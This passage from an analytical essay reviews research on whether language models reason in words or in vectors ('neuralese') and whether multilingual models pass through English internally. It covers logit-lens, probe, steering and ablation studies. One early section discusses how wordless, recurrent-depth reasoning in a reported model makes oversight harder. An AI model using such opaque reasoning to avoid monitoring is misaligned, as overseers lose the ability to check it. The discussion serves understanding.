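| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Written reasoning | 41.9% | – | 79.0% | – |

CODI did as well as written reasoning on both tasks, so a model of this size doesn't need words for them. In arithmetic, both methods relied on the vectors. In the other task, the vectors made almost no difference, although earlier researchers had interpreted them as a search through several paths at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that didn't feed its vectors back. They advise treating such vectors as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

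Their results count against the idea that reasoning has to be in natural language, but not against Fodor's hypothesis, because the vectors might still have sentence-like structure. To find out, researchers would have to look for fillers and roles in the vectors, as McCoy and colleagues did in ordinary models.

Wordless reasoning became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth". In this design, the vectors pass through some layers several times before the model writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times, which makes it effectively eight layers deep. Fortune (2026) explained that part of such a model's reasoning is not in natural language, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,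 replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this suggests Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Looping lets a model take more steps between tokens, but a fixed number of loops still limits how many it can take.

AI researchers call this kind of wordless reasoning "neuralese", and Astral Codex Ten loosely describes the vector as the AI's "language of thought".

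### The efficiency attenuation argument

Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, argues against the language of thought more directly. Zhang imagines two AI agents that learn to cooperate using a private code people can't interpret, and that do worse when they have to use a code people can read. Zhang reasons that if the agents thought in something like a language, they would lose little efficiency by putting their thoughts into the readable code. A large loss would suggest that they think in some other format.

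In Zhang's experiment, two small neural networks moved around a five-by-five grid and had to be on the treasure's square at the same time. At every step, each network sent its partner one of four symbols. Some pairs learned for themselves which symbols to send. For the others, a fixed rule chose the symbol based on the treasure's direction from the sender. By the end of training, the pairs that learned their own symbols needed 28.7 steps on average, and the pairs with the fixed rule needed 43.2, about 50% more.

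The experiment doesn't test the argument. Zhang trained the two groups separately, so no agents ever had to give up a private code for a readable one. Both codes also consist of four single symbols with no rules for combining them, so neither is more like a language than the other. The agents didn't need to communicate, either. Each could see the treasure and its own position, and no square is more than eight steps from the corner where an agent starts, so both could have walked to the treasure and waited. Averages of 28.7 and 43.2 suggest that neither group learned the task well. Zhang also reports that the learned code has an entropy, a measure of how varied its symbols are, of 2.6 bits, which is impossible because the maximum for four symbols is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

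A better experiment could support the claim that the agents don't think in the readable code. That would matter to someone who believes that AI systems think in English, but not to Fodor, who never claimed that Mentalese was easy to translate into a code people can read. Mentalese is supposed to resemble machine code, and a computer would be extremely slow if it had to write out every instruction in English and read it back.

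To challenge Fodor, Zhang would have to show that the agents' inner states have no constituents, and that the agents can still do what constituents are supposed to explain, such as handling new arrangements of familiar parts. Zhang says they coordinate across many spatial layouts "without internal combinatorial syntax", but the experiment's only probe read the symbols the agents sent each other, not the activity inside their networks.

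## Do multilingual models work through English inside?

By 2023, people were claiming that a chatbot thinks in English and translates its answer into Estonian at the last moment. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, quoted this claim and tested the general idea on Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. About 90% of the training text was English and only 0.13% was Chinese, though the Chinese text still came to 2.6 billion tokens.

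In Wendler and colleagues' main task, the prompt contained four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. The correct next token is 花, which means "flower". They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. This let them apply the logit lens to every layer and compare the probabilities of "flower" and 花. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill in a word missing from a description. They also ran the experiments with German, French and Russian words.

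In translation and gap-filling, the lens gave neither version of the word any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply, and Chinese overtook it only near the end. The largest model, which has 80 layers, went through three phases when translating into Chinese:

| Layers | Leading language | Uncertainty | Alignment with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | None | about 14 bits | about 20% |
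| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits | about 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese | low | rises to 30% |

An uncertainty of 15 bits would mean that the lens gave all of the model's 32,000 tokens the same probability. The last column shows how closely the vector lines up with the directions for words, relative to how closely those directions line up with each other.

The low alignment in the English phase counts against a literal translation step. If the model had been ready to write "flower" at that point, its vector should have lined up with words about as well as it does in the last ten layers. Instead, most of the vector points in directions that don't affect the word scores. Wendler and colleagues write that the model's "internal lingua franca is not English but concepts". They infer that the middle layers work in a "concept space" closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

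A vector can favour an English word without being English, as a small example based on a sketch by Wendler and colleagues shows. Suppose that each vector has two numbers, one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one for sweetness. The direction for "sweet" is (−0.4, 0.9), and the direction for 甜, its Chinese equivalent, is (0.8, 0.6). The vector (0, 10) represents sweetness but no language. It gives "sweet" a score of 9 and 甜 a score of 6, so the lens makes "sweet" about 20 times as probable. To write the Chinese word, the model only has to add 10 to the first number, which changes the scores to 5 and 14. The English word scores higher at first because its direction is closer to the concept, and Wendler and colleagues attribute this closeness to the amount of English in training.

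They admit that they know little about how this space is organised. The directions that don't affect word scores may also hold information about the context or about which language to write in. Part of the detour may come from how the vocabulary splits words into tokens. When the model only had to repeat a word, Chinese rose as early as English, while the other languages still came later. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

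### "Water" before "eau"

Tests on single words can't show whether a model composes whole sentences in English. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the model wrote it.

One prompt was "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'", or "The boat sailed smoothly on the". Llama-3.1-70B continued with "eau" and went on to mention a lake and the sun. The lens showed "water" in earlier layers before the model wrote "eau". Likewise, "lake" came before "lac" and "sun" before "soleil". But small grammatical words, such as "du" and "le", did not pass through English.

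Schut and colleagues found the same tendency when each model wrote 720 sentences. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but prepositions and articles seldom did in Llama and Aya-23-35B. For Mandarin, the overall share of words that passed through English was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. Gemma's high share and Aya's low share fit their training, since Gemma's developers concentrated on English and Aya's trained it on 23 languages. Some matches are impossible to judge, because a word like "water" is the same in Dutch and English.

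If Llama generated an English sentence internally and then translated it, we would expect to find the sentence's articles as well as its nouns in the middle layers. The articles are absent, which suggests that English supplies much of the vocabulary of these layers but not complete sentences.

To find out whether the English-like vectors affect what a model writes, Schut and colleagues tried to steer the models towards particular topics. They calculated a steering vector from example sentences and added it to the model's own vectors:

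new vector = old vector + γ × (vector for "love" − vector for "hate")

The number γ sets the strength. An attempt succeeded if the model's sentence contained the target word and was still coherent. Even when the model was writing in another language, vectors calculated from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from that language. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal concept space, in which vectors from every language should work about equally well.

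I think this conclusion goes too far. An English vector could hardly steer a French sentence if the two languages shared nothing inside the model. English vectors may work best because the models were trained on so much English that they represent English words more accurately, and all the languages could still share the same concepts.

Another of their own experiments points the same way. They blended a model's vector for "capital of Canada" with its vector for the Dutch "hoofdstad van Canada". If each vector is a sum of one part for Ottawa and one part for the language, a blend keeps the whole of the Ottawa part:

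α(Ottawa + Dutch) + (1 − α)(Ottawa + English) = Ottawa + α Dutch + (1 − α) English

The models still gave correct answers from the blends, and their accuracy was generally between their scores in the two languages. They were more likely to answer in English, so English seems to be at least the default for output.

### Lemons in Italian

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, separated concepts from languages by copying vectors from one prompt into another. One prompt asked the smallest Llama-2 to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. The other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They took the vector at the last token of the book prompt and put it in the same place in the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

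| Layer of the copied vector | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

At layer 14, for example, the copied vector already determines the output language but not yet which thing to name. Copying vectors instead at the position of the word to be translated produced the remaining combination, "book" in Chinese.

These results could mean that a vector has separate parts for the concept and the language, or that the model has a different code for books in each language and a separate routine for translating between each pair. To decide between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Averaging preserves any part that all five vectors share, whereas five unrelated codes would average to a vector that doesn't clearly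 represent the concept.

The model translated the averaged concept into Chinese better than it did a concept taken from one language. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The Spanish word *muñeca* can mean a doll or a wrist, but German and Russian have separate words for the two, so an average would favour the intended meaning. They found the same improvement in several other models, including a version of Aya. Llama-2 could also write a definition from an averaged vector about as well as from the word itself.

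The same method might settle the dispute about steering. If the model's concepts are shared across languages, a steering vector averaged over several languages should work at least as well as the English one.

Dumas and colleagues tested simple concepts, not words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. A model may well have language-specific concepts for words like this, even if it has a single concept of a lemon that it shares across languages.

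### Why shared concepts are not yet a language

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes thinks in a conceptual space common to several languages. Borrowing Fodor's phrase, it said this suggests "a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" The evidence came from asking the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

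The researchers could edit these components separately. When they replaced smallness with heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question, even though the replacement came from an English prompt. When they replaced oppositeness with sameness, it gave a synonym of "small", though this took six times the normal strength. They could also change only the output language. English still had an advantage, because the shared features for largeness were often connected more strongly to the English words for it than to words in other languages.

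A shared vocabulary is less than Fodor meant by a language of thought, since a vocabulary alone doesn't mark who is chasing whom. The experiment with opposites goes a little further. In it, oppositeness applies to smallness much as a function applies to its argument, and either can change while the other stays the same. But the two can't be swapped, because "the small of opposite" makes no sense. The model therefore doesn't need to mark roles to keep them apart, as it would for two animals that could each chase the other.

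Sharing concepts across languages isn't necessary for a language of thought, either. A model trained only on Turkish couldn't share concepts across languages, but it could still have inner sentences.

Other experiments suggest that models share some grammar as well as vocabulary across languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), researchers trained edits on a grammatical construction in one language and then applied them to the same construction in others. The edits worked significantly better there than on controls, and carried over to different words. According to *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), versions of Llama and Aya use many of the same attention heads for translation, whatever the two languages. A head that favours correct translations for one pair of languages does so for almost every other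 pair.

To count as a language of thought, the shared grammar would have to include roles. McCoy and colleagues moved words between roles in English sentences by adding and subtracting vectors. One could calculate such an edit from English and try it on the Turkish "Kediler köpekleri kovalar" ("Cats chase dogs"), in which the verb comes last and a suffix marks "dogs" as the object. If the edit changed the meaning to "Dogs chase cats", the two languages would share much more than vocabulary, because they would also represent roles in the same way.

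### Models with less English, or none

Llama-2 could have developed a shared space because English dominated its training and pulled the other languages towards it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 90% and 20% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. They also trained one model on only those four languages.

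They used an additional network to break each model's activity into features, then measured how evenly each feature was active across the languages:

score = −Σ *p* log *p* ÷ log 5

Here *p* is the share of a feature's activity that falls in one language, and the sum runs over all five languages. A feature scores 0 if it is active only in French, about 0.43 if it is equally active in French and German, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

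In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6, so a shared space doesn't require English or any other dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues call it an architectural property, but their experiments don't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Every model was trained to predict text in several languages with a limited number of weights, which would favour using the same weights for different languages. The pattern was also missing from their 4-layer models, where all layers had similar scores.

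As English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between other languages' features and those for English rose from 77% to 84%. So the amount of English seems to affect which features the languages share more than whether they share any. These models are small, with at most 178 million parameters, but Harrasse and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a Llama model with about a billion.

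Larger models for Japanese show what happens when another language has a bigger share. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models of the same size:

| Model | Training text | Latent language for Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
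| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

English was almost absent from LLM-jp's middle layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences. The lens showed more Japanese than English when the model had to produce Chinese, but more English when it had to produce French. The model seems to use whichever of its two main languages is closer to the language it has to produce.

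A larger study by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, added models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic. Models that began with balanced training relied mainly on their specialised language, except for a French one, whose results the researchers attribute to words shared by French and English. Most of the models that began as Llama-2 still relied mainly on English after further training. When translating the French "préparation" into Chinese (准备), for example, Llama-2 favoured the fragment "prepar" in its middle layers and LLM-jp favoured the Japanese 準備, while Swallow mixed the two.

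The latent language doesn't have to be an ordinary written language. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) mentions research by Saji and colleagues in which models processed words from non-Roman scripts through romanized spellings.

Zhong and colleagues found that the inner English word sometimes stands for the wrong concept, so these results are about more than labels. When they asked in Japanese about the longest river in "our country", Llama-2's middle layers favoured the Mississippi. The later layers moved towards Japan, but the final answer was still inappropriate. The models trained on more Japanese adjusted better.

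A word's closeness to a shared concept can't explain this error, because "Mississippi" isn't a translation of any Japanese river's name. Llama-2's training data may simply contain far more about American rivers. Unlike most questions, this one also depends on the language it is asked in, because only the use of Japanese indicates which country is "ours". A model that discarded information about the language too early would lose that clue.

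### Does English matter less in larger models?

Larger models might rely less on English because they have room for more languages. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, compared three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages. For each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate

log [P(answers in the prompt's language) ÷ P(the same answers in English)]

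The result is positive if the layer favours the prompt's language and negative if it favours English. In the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, the middle layers favoured English. In the 27-billion-parameter version, layers from 22 onwards favoured the prompt's language. The two larger Qwen models also came to favour the prompt's language, but the smallest did not.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, because the two studies measured different things. A large model could use more shared features and also do more to prepare words in the prompt's language. The prompts also contained the answer choices in their own language but not in English, so larger models may just be better at picking up words from the prompt.

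Lim and colleagues also found that models tended to be less accurate and less consistent in languages where they worked more in the prompt's language and relied less on English, although the effect was weaker in larger models. Pushing the vectors towards English improved the smaller models' results.

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, found a similar connection in individual questions. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, they copied vectors from the English version into the model's middle layers as it processed the other version. This corrected more answers than copying vectors from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter. The model could therefore use the content of an English vector while processing a French or Thai question, which would be hard to explain if each language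 had its own code. Many of its mistakes may occur because the French or Thai text doesn't produce the same internal state as the English text.

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) also found a shared code with an advantage for English. The researchers trained probes to tell from a model's vectors whether a maths problem has a solution. A single probe for English, French and Greek did at least as well as a separate probe for each. But in all six models, including two with extra training for languages other than English, the signal was clearest in English and weakest in Greek.

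English may not keep this advantage. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, point out that recent models sometimes do better in another language than in English, which would be odd if they had to go through English first. They found that models gradually develop a small set of weights that aren't specific to any language and matter a great deal to performance.

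### The same maths problem in six languages

A model could use the same concept of a book in every language and still solve problems differently in each. For simple arithmetic, models do seem to share some processing across languages. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) cites work in which Lan and colleagues found a common circuit for digits and Spanish number words. Liu and colleagues interrupted models as they reasoned about maths problems in 11 languages. They found that the models' internal predictions developed in much the same way in each language and broadly followed the pattern for English.

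Similar patterns could still come from different mechanisms. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) examined this in five models, using school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only the problems for which a model had produced valid reasoning in all six languages, then fed that reasoning back through the model and recorded the model's vectors.

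They first looked for layers in which the languages had the same geometry, so that two problems with similar vectors in English, for example, would also have similar vectors in Russian. They then trained sparse autoencoders with an extra penalty that encouraged similar features for the same problem in every language. This made the features more alike at nearly every layer, but it didn't consistently make them more interchangeable between languages. The results also varied greatly between models and appeared at different depths.

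A model's vectors for English and Russian problems could have the same pattern even if parts of one set don't work in the other. Similarly, two maps of a city can show the same distances between landmarks, but if one has north at the top and the other has east, a grid reference copied between them will lead to the wrong place. Dumas and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using vectors from several languages together in a single translation, but they did so for single words, and a maths problem takes several steps.

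## What would show that a model thinks mainly in one language?

Someone who says that a model thinks in English could mean any of four things, and each needs its own test:

- The decoding claim is that a tool such as the logit lens turns the model's middle-layer vectors into English words. To test it, researchers read words out of those layers while the model works in other languages.
- The nearness claim is that the middle-layer vectors for a Turkish sentence lie closer to those for English text than to those for Turkish text. Testing it means recording vectors for text in many languages and checking which group a new vector belongs to.
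- The dependence claim is that the model needs states specific to English to get its answers. The test is to remove those states and see whether the answers get worse.
- The concept claim is that English has shaped the model's stock of concepts, so that it draws distinctions where English does. Testing it requires models that learned from different mixtures of languages.

Most of the evidence for an English pivot concerns decoding, but "thinks in English" sounds more like a claim about dependence. Either can occur without the other. In the earlier example of "sweet" and 甜, the lens ranked the English word higher although the vector represented no language. A model could also depend on an English state that no single word expresses, which the lens would not detect.

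### Three probes on the same vectors

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) checked whether different ways of finding a model's latent language agree, by applying three probes to the same activation vectors in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

The logit lens gave results that were hard to interpret for some models, because a layer may not encode words the way the last layer does. This mismatch tends to be greater in earlier layers.

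The tuned lens tries to fix this by adding a translation step for each layer:

estimated final vector = *A h* + *b*

Researchers train the matrix *A* and the list *b* to predict the last-layer vector from the middle-layer vector *h*, then score words as usual. (The Jacobian lens makes a similar correction, but calculates it from the effects of small changes.) But this training rewards the tuned lens for matching the model's final output. If a model reads and replies in Turkish, the tuned lens can learn to turn any sign of Turkish text in a middle layer into Turkish words, even if the layer itself favours English ones. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that this partly hides the middle layers' language.

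The third probe ignores words. For each layer, they collected vectors from up to 100 prompts in each language and summarised each language's vectors as a bell-shaped cloud with a centre and a spread. Together the clouds form a Gaussian mixture. For a new vector *h*, the probe calculates

P(language | *h*) = density of that language's cloud at *h* ÷ sum of the densities of all the clouds at *h*

For example, suppose each vector has only one number, the Turkish cloud is centred on 0 and the English cloud on 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A vector at 1 is about 98% likely to be Turkish, and a vector at 2 is equally likely to be either. A vector at −6 would be unusual for both languages, but the probe would give it a probability of almost 100% of being Turkish, because it only compares the clouds with each other.

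This probe is biased towards the language of the input. The Turkish cloud for layer 15 comes from Turkish text at that layer, so a new Turkish sentence will usually fall inside it if the layer keeps much trace of the language. It is therefore more surprising when the probe labels a Turkish sentence as English than when the logit lens does.

For translation and other tasks with known answers, Bayazit and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the answer in each language. For exam questions in ten languages other than English, they decoded short continuations from the middle layers and used a separate program to identify their language. The table compares three models, of which Apertus did best on multilingual questions.

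| Model | Logit lens, translating between languages other than English | Mixture probe on exam questions, when it doesn't choose the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | English often keeps a fairly high probability | Chooses English or another language |
| Aya-23-8B | English is weaker | Chooses English much more often for some layers, then less |
| Apertus-8B | English is weaker still | Almost always chooses a language other than English |

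The probes' results differed most for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. Just past the middle of its layers, the logit lens still showed a large share of English, while the mixture probe and the tuned lens favoured the language of the question. In OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, the mixture probe identified one language with high confidence at nearly every layer, yet the words decoded from the model were still biased towards English.

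Bayazit and colleagues also examined OLMo-2 and Apertus at ten points during training. At every point, the logit lens and the mixture probe seldom indicated the same language, especially for Apertus. Neither further training on instructions nor the subject of the questions changed the results much. The researchers conclude that the probes reveal different aspects of how a model handles languages, and that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim". They made no causal interventions and had no independent way to tell which probe was right.

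Some disagreement between the logit lens and the mixture probe is expected, because the first tests decoding and the second tests nearness. Llama-3.1 could satisfy one claim and not the other. The conflict between the logit lens and the tuned lens is harder to explain, because both are supposed to test decoding. The logit lens may exaggerate English and the tuned lens may hide it, so the many English words in middle layers are weaker evidence for the decoding claim than they seem.

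### A trace of language at every layer

Many researchers describe the middle layers as language-neutral, with language-specific processing before and after them. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, October 2026) challenges this picture with a study of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. Martins and Dunn trained a classifier at each layer to identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in from its averaged vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.91 at the first layer and at least 0.88 at every other layer.

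Martins and Dunn also used European Parliament speeches in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At the first, eighth and last layers, the vectors for 98–99% of the sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the averages for the other two. They conclude that the vectors are organised mainly by language at every layer, even when the content is the same.

This conclusion goes beyond the comparison they made. An average over hundreds of thousands of sentences contains little of any one sentence's content, so distance from that average mostly measures language. That distance doesn't show whether a Portuguese sentence about fishing quotas is closer to its Spanish translation or to a Portuguese sentence about something else.

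Martins and Dunn's results refute the idea that the middle layers discard the language of the input. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a shared concept space, since a vector can have separate parts for language and concept. A "language-neutral middle" can therefore only mean that some part of each vector is neutral.

The classifier is also only a probe, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) repeats the usual warning that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Testing the dependence claim therefore requires an intervention.

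### Does the model need the English?

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, removed language-specific information from ten models as they solved problems. For each model, they averaged the vectors for each of several languages and separated what the averages shared from how they differed. They then removed the differences from the middle layers and put them back in the upper layers, so that the model could still reply in the right language. On maths problems in 11 languages, average accuracy rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

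So the models don't seem to need much information specific to Thai or Russian to solve a problem in Thai or Russian. It is harder to say whether they need English. In the model whose vectors Zhao and colleagues plotted, the vectors for other languages moved towards the English ones after the removal, while the English ones hardly moved. The stronger the removal, the more often the model replied in English. What remained might have been English, or neutral content that happens to lie near English. The experiment can't distinguish between these because it left the English vectors almost intact.

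Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tried to separate the choice of language from the content. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the vector at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In a 34-layer Gemma 3 model, a vector copied at layer 16 usually made the model write English, and a vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. Using a vector from the same sentence helped only from layer 17 onward. In a reading test, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Choices between languages other than English mostly came later, around layers 22 to 24. Llama and Qwen models showed the same order at different depths.

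Qian and Scherrer interpret the signal at layer 16 as a default setting for English. But in the runs that switched to English, the copied vectors came from prompts containing a request for English, so they may have encoded that request. Either way, the signal had little to do with the sentence's meaning, so it is more an instruction about output than a medium for working out the answer.

Models' visible behavior provides better evidence of dependence. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that could use a translation tool and often translated a task into English before planning. Without the tool, three of the four models behaved less consistently across languages; the fourth had translated the least. Telling models to reason in the language of the task failed more than 99% of the time. These agents depend on the English they write, but their internal vectors may not depend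 on English.

### A second language changes the first

To test the concept claim, researchers need to know how a model's concepts would differ if it had learned other languages. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. They wanted to know, for instance, whether learning a second language changes where a model places "wedding dress" between red and white.

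Different models use different coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's vectors to match another's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then compared where the two models placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts. Their baseline was the difference between English-only models whose training started from different random numbers. The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this baseline in all 32 comparisons. The difference persisted when both models had seen the same amount of English, and was largest on average in the middle layers.

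English concepts therefore depend partly on what else a model has learned, which counts against a strong version of the concept claim, that English alone fixes them. Mukherjee and colleagues can't say why the concepts moved. The other language may have contributed its own associations, or it may only have competed with English for capacity in a small network. English made up half of the bilingual models' training, so the study doesn't show what happens when one language dominates.

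### Borrowed meanings, borrowed grammar

If English shapes a model's concepts or serves as a stage in its processing, English meanings might appear in its output in other languages. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, give the example of the French word *cravate*, which means a necktie. One model wrote a French sentence in which someone used a *cravate* to pull a horse's saddle, as if the word could mean anything that ties.

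Researchers took 100 English words with many meanings, translated each into nine languages, and asked 16 models for five meanings of each translation. Another model checked the meanings against a dictionary. The share it rejected ranged from 20% for a large version of Apertus to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B. About 70% of the rejected meanings they tested from Llama models were valid meanings of the original English word.

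That 70% is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the words started out as English words with an unusual number of meanings, and there was no comparison with, say, a German dictionary. Some words may not have five meanings, which would force a model to invent or borrow some. The checking model also agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time, so some of the rejected meanings may have been correct. Badanin and colleagues say the result doesn't prove what causes the errors inside a model.

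In *I play of the cello*, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of English on models' grammar with that of other languages. They tested whether 39 models gave a higher probability to native constructions, such as "Je joue du violoncelle", than to word-for-word copies of English ones, such as "Je joue le violoncelle", correcting for sentence length and how common the words were. Models generally made more mistakes in other languages than in English, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Nakai and colleagues also wrote Japanese sentences that copied constructions from English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese. Models had more trouble rejecting the copies from English than those from the other languages.

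An inner stage in English would explain these results, but so would poor translations from English in the training data, which Nakai and colleagues didn't rule out. A model trained on enough bad French would write bad French without any English state being active. Borrowed meanings could help separate the two explanations. A necktie and a drawn match have little in common, so if a model treated *cravate* as meaning a drawn match, the English word "tie" would be the likely link, though that link might have formed during training.

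### Warmer in Hindi than in English

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude subjective tasks, such as commenting on a plan. The conversations covered 20 languages and three Claude models. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to joke and to affirm people's ideas. In English and Russian it was more rigorous, challenging assumptions and asking for evidence. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

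These are differences of degree. Anthropic's four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigor, account for only about 15% of the variation in expressed values. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the values, so a Claude model was judging Claude models. Anthropic checked the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

In the simplest version of an inner English, Claude composes a reply in English and then translates it, so its values should be roughly the same in every language. Translation could add polite phrases in Hindi, but it shouldn't remove an objection to someone's business plan. The result therefore counts against that version, but not against every version, because a model that worked in English could still detect that the user wrote in Hindi and adjust its reply, as bilingual people do. Anthropic doesn't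 know the cause but suggests that the amount and type of training text in each language may play a part.

### A test with twin models

To settle this question, researchers would need models that differ only in their dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues trained matched models on data ranging from 90% English to none, but they never made another language dominant. The 2025 study *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* comes closer, because its 1.1-billion-parameter models were trained with English, Russian or both as the main support for related languages.

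The proposed test would use models of about that size and three mixtures of training text:

| Mixture | English | Russian | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-dominant | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Russian-dominant | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Balanced | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Training three models on each mixture, from different random starting points, would show how much models vary by chance. All nine would share a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language. The training text should exclude translations as far as possible, since Turkish text translated from English could bring English meanings into the Russian-dominant models. The questions would be in Turkish and Chinese, which have the same share in both lopsided mixtures. Each model would answer with the number of an option, so it wouldn't have to write in any language.

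Removing the English-specific states is the hardest step. The experimenters could find a direction *e*, of length 1, along which vectors for English text differ on average from vectors for the other languages. They would then set each vector's component in that direction to *m*, its average value for the other languages:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *e* − *m*) *e*

They would do this at every position in all the middle layers, because a later layer might otherwise rebuild what they had removed. They would keep removing directions until a classifier could no longer tell English from the other languages. This could still miss English words that the model uses internally for every language, because those would be present whether the text was English or Turkish. So they should also remove whatever distinguishes the direction for "spider" from the directions for its translations. If a state survived both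 steps, there would be little reason to call it specifically English.

Any large edit may damage a model, so they would remove the Russian-specific states in the same way for comparison. Suppose that in the English-dominant models, removing English costs 20 points of accuracy on Turkish questions and removing Russian costs 3. In the Russian-dominant models, the costs are 4 and 18. The effect of the dominant language is then

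(20 − 3) − (4 − 18) = 31 points

If every removal cost 5 points because of general damage, the effect would be 0.

To test the concept claim, experimenters would need many pairs of ideas that English and Russian divide differently. Russian has one everyday word, *ruka*, for both the hand and the arm, but separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. English has separate words for the hand and the arm, but one basic word for both blues. The experimenters would measure how far apart the model's representations of the two ideas in each pair are when it processes Turkish or Chinese sentences describing them.

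Researchers should write down their predictions, including the layers they apply to, before training the models. With 24 layers, three probes and two test languages, there are 144 results to check, and English will come first in some of them by chance. A difference should count only if it is larger than the differences between models trained on the same mixture.

| Claim | Prediction for the English-dominant models | Result that would refute it |
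|---|---|---|
| Decoding | English words lead in the middle layers | English words lead no more often than on unrelated prompts |
| Nearness | Vectors for Turkish and Chinese questions lie closest to English text | They lie closest to text in their own language, or far from all the clouds |
| Dependence | Removing English costs much more accuracy than removing Russian | It costs no more than removing Russian or a random part of the same size |
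| Concepts | Hand and arm are further apart than in the Russian-dominant models, and the two blues are closer together | The distances differ no more than between models trained on the same mixture |

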